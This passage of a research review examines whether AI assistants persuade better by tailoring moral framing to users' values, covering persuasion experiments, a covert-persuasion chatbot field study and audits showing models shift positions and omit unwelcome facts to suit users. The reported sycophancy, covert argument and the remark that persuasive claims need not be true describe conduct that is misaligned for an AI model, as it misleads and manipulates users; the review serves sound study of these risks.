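Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary arguments. They used conversations from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards the challenger a "delta".

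A language model labelled each comment for 19 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement and tradition. The researchers then measured the distance between the values the poster and the challenger expressed. In the opening exchange, this distance had no clear relationship with the odds of a delta. Over the whole conversation, the odds were about a third lower when the distance was one standard deviation greater.

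Challengers also did slightly better when the values they usually expressed in other conversations were close to the poster's. Departing further from their usual values did not help.

The whole-conversation result doesn't show whether shared values lead to persuasion or result from it, because the measure includes what the poster wrote later in the conversation. Challengers may succeed by picking up on what the poster cares about, but a poster who is being persuaded may also start to talk in the challenger's terms.

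Open-mindedness is another possible explanation, because open-minded posters may talk longer, which gives shared values more time to appear, and may also be more willing to award a delta. Successful conversations were longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6 for unsuccessful ones, and the analysis did not adjust for length. To find out whether shared values cause persuasion, researchers would have to randomly assign half of the challengers to argue from the poster's values.

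In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's answers to the moral foundations questionnaire and told it to argue for transgender rights in terms that fitted those answers. Participants ended up about 4.8 points warmer towards transgender people, on a 100-point scale, when the two foundations GPT-4o emphasized most were also their own top two than when neither matched. A week later there was no detectable difference.

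The chatbot put fairness first in about nine out of ten conversations, so most people who got a good match already valued fairness. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for participants' values, politics and earlier feelings, but people who got a match may still have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

### How accurate does the guess have to be?

Whether to tailor depends on what a right guess gains, what a wrong one loses, and what the assistant could have achieved without guessing. Call the gain from a correct guess *g*, the loss from a wrong guess *b*, and the gain from one frame that suits nearly everyone *s*. If the assistant guesses correctly with probability *p*, tailoring gains *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. It beats the shared frame when:

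*p* > (*s* + *b*) / (*g* + *b*)

In an example with invented numbers, a message that matches the person's values raises support by 4 points compared with a plain answer, a mismatched one lowers it by 4, and giving everyone the same message about care raises it by 2. Guessing each person's values then raises support more than the care message does only if the guess is right more than (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the time.

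| Accuracy of the guess | Average gain from tailoring (invented) | Average gain from the shared frame (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2 |

If an assistant guesses people's values correctly 60% of the time, tailoring does some good, and the tailored answers would outperform the plain answer in a test. But the assistant would do better to use the shared frame instead of guessing.

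The accuracy the assistant needs depends on how much each message helps or harms. If a wrong guess did no harm, 50% accuracy would be enough. If the care message gained 3 points instead of 2, the assistant would need about 88% accuracy. If a matched message were no better than the shared one, the assistant would gain nothing even from knowing the user perfectly.

Reinero and colleagues found that wrong guesses backfired particularly among moderates and conservatives. This suggests that *b* is larger for these groups and that their threshold is therefore higher. Advocates recommend moral reframing most often for these same groups.

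Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because a correct guess of "care" doesn't change the message the user receives. Suppose an assistant has 100 users. It guesses care for 80 of them and is right about 70, and it guesses loyalty for the other 20 and is right about 8. It is right about 78% of all users, but only 40% of those to whom it sends a different message. With the same invented gains and losses, those 20 users would move by −0.8 points on average. If the care message gained its usual 2 points with them, the assistant would have done better to send it to all 100.

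### Guessing from a label or a chat history

Guessing a person's top value from their party is unlikely to be right 75% of the time, because at least three-quarters of the party's supporters would need to share the same top value. If care were that value in both parties, knowing a person's party would not change the message.

Labels seem more informative than they are because people confuse what is distinctive about a group with what is common in it. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair. People associate it with the Irish because it is much rarer everywhere else, but only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it. Psychologists measure how distinctive a trait is by dividing its frequency in the group by its frequency in a comparison group.

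Moral values can mislead in the same way. Suppose 15% of conservatives and 5% of liberals put purity first, while 50% of conservatives and 60% of liberals put care first. Purity seems like the conservative value because conservatives are three times as likely as liberals to put it first. But an assistant that assumed every conservative puts purity first would be wrong about 85% of them.

Jeoung and colleagues asked several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on political issues, and compared the answers with the views of actual supporters. The models often exaggerated the parties' positions, and did so more than human survey respondents. Warning a model about the error reduced it but did not remove it. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a party label still gives any model only limited information about a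 person's values.

A long chat history contains much more evidence of a person's values, though not necessarily enough to guess them correctly. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot about their daily lives for around a month, sending 159 messages each on average. A model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a 57-question survey of values. Its predictions agreed moderately well with people's own answers, but tended to overrate independence and underrate tradition.

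The model also gave too much weight to whatever people happened to talk about. One participant pointed out that if he kept talking about work, the bot would base its impression of him on work, and "my job is just a certain part of my life". A saved note such as "family comes first for this user" could be wrong for the same reason if the assistant wrote it while helping the user plan a family reunion.

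Users may not catch these errors. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, even though the predictions were only moderately accurate. A user's feeling of being understood therefore doesn't prove that the assistant guessed correctly.

### Asking instead

The assistant could ask the mother what matters most to her in deciding about the vaccine. If asking raised its accuracy to 90%, tailoring would gain 3.2 points in the invented example, 1.2 more than the care message would. Asking would be worthwhile if that extra gain outweighed the interruption. It may well do so for someone making a difficult decision, but someone who only wants to know how well the vaccine works may find the question tiresome or intrusive.

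Asking a person about the decision at hand is probably more useful than giving them a general questionnaire. A person can put loyalty first in most of life and still think about vaccines mainly in terms of side effects. The canvassers in New England heard people's values while discussing the issue itself, and could adjust if an appeal didn't work. An assistant can do the same if it treats the first answer as provisional.

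An assistant also has to use what it learns about a person's values. In the experiment by Crabtree and colleagues, GPT-4o had every participant's questionnaire answers, yet the two moral foundations it mainly appealed to matched the participant's top two in only 36% of conversations. One of the two matched in 48%, and neither did in 16%. The accuracy that matters in the calculation is therefore how often the message fits the person, not how often the assistant knows the person's values.

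Asking also lets the user decline any moral framing. The mother may reply that she just wants the figures, which the assistant could not have guessed from her church or party.

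## Does tailoring make AI-written arguments more persuasive?

Knowing a user's values helps an assistant persuade them only if a message tailored to those values works better than an untailored one. Researchers have tried to measure that difference with AI-written text since 2023, soon after ChatGPT made it cheap to write a separate message for every reader.

Tailoring added little to the effect of AI conversations in recent experiments. A conversation with an AI model typically moved people's political views by about ten percentage points, far more than the messages in the megastudy of the most-cited climate messages. In the largest experiment, giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Most of these experiments tailored messages to demographics or personality, and only a few tested moral frames.

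### Five climate speeches by ChatGPT

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported an early and direct test of AI-written moral frames in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In February 2023, they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for a short political ad supporting climate action that was "tailored to people scoring high on the moral foundation of fairness". They used the same kind of one-line prompt for the other four foundations, without defining any of the foundations.

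The fairness speech argued that climate change does the most harm to low-income communities and people of color. The loyalty speech asked readers to stand up for "the people and places that you love" and mentioned rising seas and resilient infrastructure.

Matz and colleagues then asked 192 people to imagine hearing the five speeches from five politicians. Each person divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found them, and later filled in the moral foundations questionnaire. For three of the foundations, people with higher scores gave more points to the matching speech.

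| Foundation | Link between a person's score and their points for the matching speech |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.25 |
| Authority | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 |
| Care | none detected |
| Purity | none detected |

The numbers are standardized coefficients, so someone who scored one standard deviation above average on fairness gave the fairness speech about a quarter of a standard deviation more points. Most of the variation in people's choices therefore had other causes. Since most people value care highly, the care speech may have appealed to both high and low scorers on care.

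Dividing 100 points among five speeches measures which ones a person prefers, but even someone who found all five useless had to hand out the points. Matz and colleagues chose this method to remove differences in how much people already supported climate action. But none of the five speeches was untailored, so the result can't show whether a person who values loyalty would have found the loyalty speech better than an untailored one.

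The effects on money were small or absent. In a follow-up, 196 people read the speeches one at a time and said how much they would donate to each politician, up to $100. The researchers used people's politics instead of their questionnaire scores. For each standard deviation that a person was more liberal, the amount they would give for the care and fairness speeches rose by about $2 relative to the other three.

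In a preregistered version with 320 people, each participant read only one climate speech, about either fairness or loyalty. This is closer to using an assistant, which normally gives one answer. People still rated a speech as more effective when it matched their politics, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they said they would donate.

In their last study, Matz and colleagues compared ads tailored to personality with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome, tailored to their most distinctive personality trait. People who saw a tailored ad first were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic one first. The same method had no clear effect for Nike sneakers.

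GPT-3.5 is an old model. When the researchers gave it a person's whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining them. Current models write much better, so the 2023 speeches may understate how persuasive a moral frame can be. The speeches are still evidence that a model needs almost no instruction to frame an argument morally.

### When people know about the tailoring

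Another personality study tested whether people still prefer a matched ad when they know how it was made. Matz and colleagues showed 471 people pairs of iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved. One group knew nothing about the ads' origin. A second learned that an AI had written them, and a third also learned that the researchers had asked it to tailor them to different personalities.

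People tended to prefer the ad that matched their own personality, and the disclosures made no detectable difference to this.

With only about 157 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate reduction. The third group knew that the ads had been tailored to various kinds of people, but nobody told them that their own ad had been chosen because of their answers. People also expect a sales pitch from a phone ad. They might react quite differently if they asked an assistant a medical question and learned that it had picked a moral reason for them.

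### Finding a message persuasive and changing one's mind

Most of these results show how persuasive people found a message. To find out whether it changed their minds, researchers have to ask their opinions before and after they read it, or compare their opinions with those of people who read something else.

Readers' ratings of an answer can easily fail to reflect its effect on them. A parent who has already vaccinated her children may rate the loyalty version of the measles answer as excellent even though it doesn't change her opinion. A hesitant parent may find the same answer preachy and still learn from it how well the vaccine works.

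Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also relied on ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to aim messages at them. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political ads for people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. Readers rated ChatGPT's ads slightly lower as the mismatch between ad and reader grew. For GPT-3's ads, the drop was just short of statistically significant.

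Simchon and colleagues estimated that matching would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the estimate doesn't measure how many would change their view. They defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation, so people could often rate a message highly without changing their attitudes or intentions.

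*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar result for conversational style. In its experiments, researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked people for charitable donations. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

### Tailoring to demographics

The most striking result in favor of tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 debate people. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) puts the effect at an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, which would raise an even chance to about 64%.

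The 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4, which had personal information about its opponent, with human debaters who had none. *Successive Training Stages* treats the figure as the effect of personalization, but it also includes the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the information.

Hackenburg and Margetts made a similar comparison in 2024, using written political messages instead of debates. They found that a leading model's messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographic attributes, such as age, gender, race and party.

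Teeny and Matz objected that the model had hardly personalized the messages, and that ten simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for a psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point and agreed that other models or methods might do better. They called the second objection puzzling, because decades of research link these demographic attributes to political views and campaigns have access to them. They also noted that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not.

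Tailoring can't help much if the model barely uses the information it is given, and demographics are a weak guide to a person's values. But the defenders of psychological tailoring relied heavily on ratings of persuasiveness, and finding no effect on attitudes is better evidence about persuasion than finding higher ratings.

Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customizing the message through microtargeting nor letting people interact with the AI had much more effect than one generic message. All four kinds of AI persuasion in the study changed people's attitudes compared with a control group.

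### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. Most then talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and afterwards participants rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

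The team tried three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, the model saw the person's starting opinion and written explanation. In the second, they trained models on past conversations that included this information and details such as age, education, ideology and party. In the third, a separate model used all of it to choose the most promising reply from a dozen or more candidates. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points, and none of the three methods ever added more than one.

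Other changes to the AI mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o holds a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| The instructions tell the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Developers use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
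| The model has information about the person | 0.43 |

These experiments also tested moral reframing, for which the researchers cite Feinberg and Willer's review. They randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The model was significantly less persuasive when told to use moral reframing than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

This is the strongest single result against the idea that AI assistants could persuade people better by reframing. The researchers used a plain attempt to persuade as the comparison, had a very large sample, and measured opinions instead of ratings.

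The model usually had to work out the person's values for itself, though, and wrong guesses may have lowered the average effect. Moral appeals may also have taken up space that the model would otherwise have filled with evidence. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. The result therefore shows that asking a model for moral reframing is a poor way to make it persuasive. A model that adds a well-chosen moral frame without dropping any facts might do better.

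Even the models without personal information could respond to what each person wrote, in conversations that typically lasted seven exchanges. The 0.43-point gain from personalization is therefore the effect of knowing about someone in advance, on top of what a model learns by talking to them. An assistant's saved notes on a user would offer the same kind of advantage.

### Right and wrong tailoring in donation appeals

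In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers then wrote short social media posts for cancer charities, some generic and some tailored to one of the groups. Participants saw six posts, including some written for their own group and some deliberately mismatched posts written for their opposite. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. Participants could divide a real 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

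In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, each correctly tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the first experiment found a loss from wrong guesses but no gain from right ones, while the second found a gain from right guesses but no loss from wrong ones. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but replaced the human posts with ones written by ordinary people for others like themselves. These new posts may explain much of the gain, although the analysis found no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

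In the second experiment, persuasiveness ratings did not match donations. People rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, although correct tailoring increased donations. They rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55, even though such posts raised about as much money as generic ones across both kinds of writer. A developer who relied on the ratings would have misjudged how both correct and incorrect tailoring affected donations.

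Caffier and colleagues tailored posts to readers' demographics and did not test moral frames. The stakes were also tiny, and the mismatched posts fit their readers worse than a post based on an assistant's wrong guess usually would.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. The people competed for cash prizes, but the AI was more persuasive than every group. If understanding a listener's values were the key to persuasion, skilled human persuaders should have had an advantage over the AI.

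| Human persuaders | The AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

The researchers told the AI to provide information and did not vary how much it tailored its arguments. Normally the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

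The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI also changed other things, including how much people felt it understood them. But the biggest drops were in how strong people found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

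The human persuaders were experts with money at stake. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is only indirect evidence about moral reframing, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the category mixes appeals to values with quite different techniques.

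When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Can a model plan around what someone values?

A model may tailor an argument badly because it fails to find out what the listener cares about. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a persuader tries to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three outcomes, which for AI policy might be safety, speed of development and public trust.

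The persuader knows all nine effects, but the other player doesn't know four of them. Learning two particular facts would lead that player to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead them to choose a different one. To win, the persuader must know which outcomes the player values, then reveal only the helpful facts.

In the first experiment, the other player was a simple program that changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Humans did moderately well in both versions.

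The researchers then replaced the program with people, first playing assigned roles and later acting on their own opinions. o3 was now more persuasive than the human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when o3 could see information about the other player's views. People evidently respond to things that didn't affect the program, such as fluent rhetoric.

Moore and colleagues tested how a persuader selects facts to suit a person's values, and did not compare moral wordings. Their results suggest that a model could use a saved list of a user's values well but still be poor at discovering those values in conversation. Newer models may well be better at asking about them. Their game also shows that tailoring can work by omission, because the winning strategy depends on leaving out facts that would change the other player's mind.

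### Eight weeks of everyday use

In all of these studies, researchers arranged for people to read a message or have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, in a field experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

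Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot chose which side to argue based on each person's opinion, but the experiment did not test moral framing. The chatbot also had to wait for people to bring up one policy, and most people don't often chat about economic policy. The effect may therefore have been small because the chatbot had few chances to argue, and each covert argument may have been about as persuasive as usual.

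An assistant that adds a moral frame to its everyday answers would be more like the covert chatbot than the open one. It would have far more opportunities to influence users, because it could frame every answer, not only those on one subject. But each frame would be a small part of an answer to some other question, and Kalla's result is a reason to doubt that such influence builds up quickly.

### How much comes from tailoring, and how much from facts?

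The *Levers* experiments offer the best estimate, because they tested personal information and an instruction to use facts in the same kind of conversation. Models told simply to be persuasive shifted people's views by 8.34 points. Personal information added the equivalent of about 5% of that effect, and the instruction to use facts added 27%.

Other experiments also suggest that facts help make AI arguments persuasive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories less when the researchers removed the facts from its arguments. According to Scientific American, chatbots that discussed elections were less persuasive without evidence.

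Volume explains only part of the AI's persuasiveness. In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, speed gave the AI an advantage over the experts, but limiting it to human speed, with short messages and a third as many claims, only reduced its effect from about 14 points to about 10. Much of the effect seems to come from making a competent argument that responds to what the person says.

The effect of tailoring is hard to separate completely from the effect of facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that making more claims may work because it raises the chance that readers see the argument they are most open to. If so, a model that offers 37 claims gets some of the benefit of tailoring without guessing anything about the reader. It can mention children's suffering, the neighbors and the CDC's schedule in a single answer, and let the reader decide which matters.

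Facts may have less of an advantage when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested eight strategies and measured both attitudes and behavior, such as signing petitions. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' summary of that work, effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and conversations with a lot of information were less effective at producing action. The right facts can still work, though. In their own fundraising experiment, an AI that explained what each donation to Save the Children would achieve persuaded people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did.

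There is little direct evidence on moral tailoring by AI. Of the experiments in this section, only Matz and colleagues' test of speeches and the test of a reframing instruction in *Levers* were designed to study moral frames. In the first, people somewhat preferred a speech that matched their values. In the second, a model told to reframe changed fewer minds than one not told how to argue. Crabtree and colleagues' experiment found only a correlation between well-matched arguments and greater persuasion. Even tailoring in general has received little study. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly included it.

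For now, an assistant would probably be more likely to persuade a hesitant parent by adding relevant factual claims about measles than by adding an appeal to loyalty. The claims would not have to be true, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones in the 2026 experiments, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. In *Levers*, instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

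## Do assistants already change their framing to suit the user?

In most of the AI experiments so far, researchers told a model to persuade people or tailor its text to them. In an audit, researchers test what a model does without such instructions by asking it the same question several times, changing only the information it gets about the user, and comparing the answers.

Models adapt to a user's politics, most clearly in the positions they take and the facts they leave out. It is much less clear whether they also change the moral framing while keeping the facts and the position the same, because the main audits did not measure framing separately.

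According to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), an early study, Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2023), found that models prompted with a liberal or conservative identity wrote moral justifications with the biases associated with that identity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as adapting to the perceived identity of the person writing the prompt. But an identity in a prompt can also be a role for the model to play. An assistant with notes on its user resembles a model told that a conservative is asking, not one asked to speak as a conservative.

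### Four opinions and eight questions

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's own features for remembering users. They invented two users. One prioritized gun rights, thought abortion should be illegal, opposed diversity programs and was concerned about vaccination. The other took the opposite position on each. Neither named a political party.

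The researchers either typed these opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, the settings field for lasting information about the user, or discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to memory. Then they opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects, such as how to improve America and how climate change affects the world. They also asked the same questions from an account with no information about its user.

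The answers often covered the same topics but gave different reasons. When ChatGPT relied on memory, it recommended better education to both users who asked how to improve America. The reason it gave the conservative user was that teaching national history and civics would unite the country, while the reason it gave the liberal user was that education supports democracy, a competitive economy and social mobility. Across the questions, answers to the conservative user used "economy" and "local" more, and answers to the liberal user used "democracy" and "global" more.

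Some recommendations changed too. With custom instructions, the conservative user got suggestions for America that included finishing border barriers and setting term limits for Congress, while the liberal user's included automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. The answers about climate change were nearly the same for everyone, perhaps because that question asked for facts and the one about America asked for priorities.

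This was a small study of one model, GPT-4o, which is now old. It used one invented user on each side, and the researchers asked most questions only once in each condition. They found the patterns by reading the answers, so another reader might have picked out different ones.

Measured by word overlap, ChatGPT's answers to the same user varied about as much as its answers to political opposites. Overlap here is the number of different words that two answers share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. With memory, the answers to the conservative and liberal users had an average overlap of 0.24. The conservative user's answers with memory and with custom instructions had an overlap of 0.23. The differences in reasons may still be real, but chance could account for some of them.

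### Three changes that look alike

ChatGPT's answers differed in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| What changes | In an answer about measles | In ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The frame | Both parents read the same figures, but one reads about protecting neighbors and the other about a parent's duty | Both users should want better education, for national unity or for social mobility |
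| The selection of facts | Only one parent learns that about 3 in 100 vaccinated people can still catch measles | Both users read that voter registration is necessary, but only the liberal one reads about problems with the current system |
| The position | One parent reads that the child should have the vaccine, the other that waiting is reasonable | One user should want border barriers, the other automatic voter registration |

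Even in the education example, the policies changed along with the framing. The answer to the conservative user proposed more civics teaching, and the answer to the liberal user proposed free or affordable college.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) mention a narrow definition by Sharma and colleagues, in which a model matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. The paper's own definition also covers "perspective sycophancy", in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. For example, a model could describe the news from a conservative perspective without agreeing with a conservative opinion. Jain, Park and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgment.

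Moral reframing keeps the claim fixed and changes the reasons to suit the listener, while sycophancy changes the claim itself to bring it closer to the listener's view. Heavy moral reframing might count as sycophancy on the broad definition, which would blur this useful distinction. An assistant that appeals to loyalty to argue for the vaccine with a parent who doubts it is reframing while disagreeing with the parent. If it instead told the parent "you're right to be suspicious", it would be sycophantic without using any moral frame.

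A changed frame with the same facts and the same position therefore doesn't deserve the name, whatever else may be wrong with it.

A changed position usually does, if the user's opinion or political group caused the change. The exception is a question whose answer properly depends on the person. The parent of a six-month-old should get different advice about a vaccine from the parent of a four-year-old, because the child's age affects when the vaccine is due, but the parent's party doesn't affect how well the vaccine works. When a user asks which policy best fits their own values, those values are part of the question.

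An assistant that changes which facts it includes is sycophantic when it leaves out those the user would not welcome. If it omits the 3 in 100 figure when answering an enthusiastic parent, or the 97% figure when answering a doubtful one, every sentence in the answer may be true, but the answer has still moved towards what the parent already believes.

### An audit of 13 models

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closest to measuring these changes separately. They started with 450 policy questions that divide the American left and right, on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each question, they had GPT-4.1 write a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air quality rules lead to 22% more new investment in renewable energy but raise compliance costs for local manufacturers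 by 12%.

Thirteen models then gave an opinion on each news item in up to 200 words. The news item stayed the same while the researchers varied two kinds of information about the user:

- **Identity.** The model received a description of one of nine political groups identified by the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives".
- **Opinion.** The user argued for one side in a first-person passage, using the evidence in the news item.

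Each of the 13 models answered with neither kind of information about the user, with each kind alone, and with both. Three AI models, two of which were also among the 13, scored every answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). An answer's shift is its score minus the model's score when it had no information about the user.

When told only a user's political identity, all 13 models shifted towards the views expected of that group. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by up to 9 points to the right for conservative groups and 7 to the left for liberal ones. Most models also responded to users' stated opinions, but the models most affected were often different. Llama 3.3 was among the least affected by identity and the most affected by opinion, while Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion. Models more susceptible to one signal tended to be less susceptible to the other (a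 rank correlation of −0.76), so a test that uses only stated opinions could miss a model that stereotypes its users.

In some cases, assistants shifted toward the typical view of a user's group even when the user had just argued against it. When a user from the group called "Committed Conservatives" argued for the left-wing side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right.

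The identity descriptions gave more detail than a label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives included their preference for military strength over diplomacy and their opposition to abortion. On some questions, a model could take the group's view directly from the description. A saved note such as "goes to church" would provide much less information.

The scores are also approximate. On 100 answers, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings, so they are more reliable for the general direction than for any single answer.

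### Does the frame change when the position doesn't?

The judges also checked every answer for four kinds of bias, and a bias counted if most of them flagged it. The figures below for framing and normative bias are approximate averages across models and policy areas.

| Flag | What the judges looked for | Nothing about the user | Identity | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Ignores trade-offs and treats one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
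| Framing | Uses loaded contrasts, or hedges more about one side than the other | about 76% | about 66% | about 72% | about 63% |
| Selection | Leaves out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Normative | Makes moral judgments or recommendations beyond the evidence | about 75% | about 70% | about 84% | about 86% |

Selection bias, where an answer leaves out one side's facts, grew the most in relative terms. Judges were three times as likely to find it when the user stated an opinion. For example, when a user described as a Faith and Flag Conservative argued against the air quality rules, Llama 3.3 replied that such rules can have "a disproportionate impact on small, local businesses and families". It did not mention the growth in renewable investment, and the judges scored the answer +8.5.

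Framing bias was very common when the model knew nothing about the user, probably because the prompt asked for an opinion. It became slightly less common when the model learned the user's identity or opinion. But the judges flagged only whether an answer was slanted, not which way, so these rates can't show whether models change their framing to suit the user. If a model's wording favored the left at first and the right after it learned that the user was conservative, the judges would flag both answers and the rate would stay the same.

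Part of the fall may come from judges flagging answers for structural bias instead of framing. With identity information, the share of Gemma 4's answers flagged for framing dropped from about 77% to 44%, while the share flagged for structural bias rose from 28% to 64%. This could happen because an answer that openly treats one side as correct needs less subtle hedging.

Fu and colleagues therefore provide no evidence that assistants change their framing while keeping the same position. They also did not test for moral framing, since the normative flag marks whether an answer contains moral judgments, but not whether those judgments appeal to care, loyalty or purity. To detect moral reframing, judges would have to label the moral foundations in each answer and then compare answers with the same facts and the same stance score.

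It may be hard to find many such pairs, because a model's moral values and its politics tend to move together. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) found that giving models particular moral values markedly shifted their answers to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a political map. The experiment gave values to the models, not to their users, but a developer who tells an assistant to explain things "in terms of loyalty" may still change its position as well as its framing.

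### Newer models and a user's choice of words

Most of the models in that audit are no longer current. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models, including the more recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the experiment, they gave models a short biography of the user followed by a multiple-choice survey question. The models' answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and as much as 1.48 for one of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

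Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Explicit statements of a person's politics therefore affected the models' responses much more than weak clues to those politics did. This is somewhat reassuring for assistants that have only a user's age or job to go on, although a long chat history could reveal much more.

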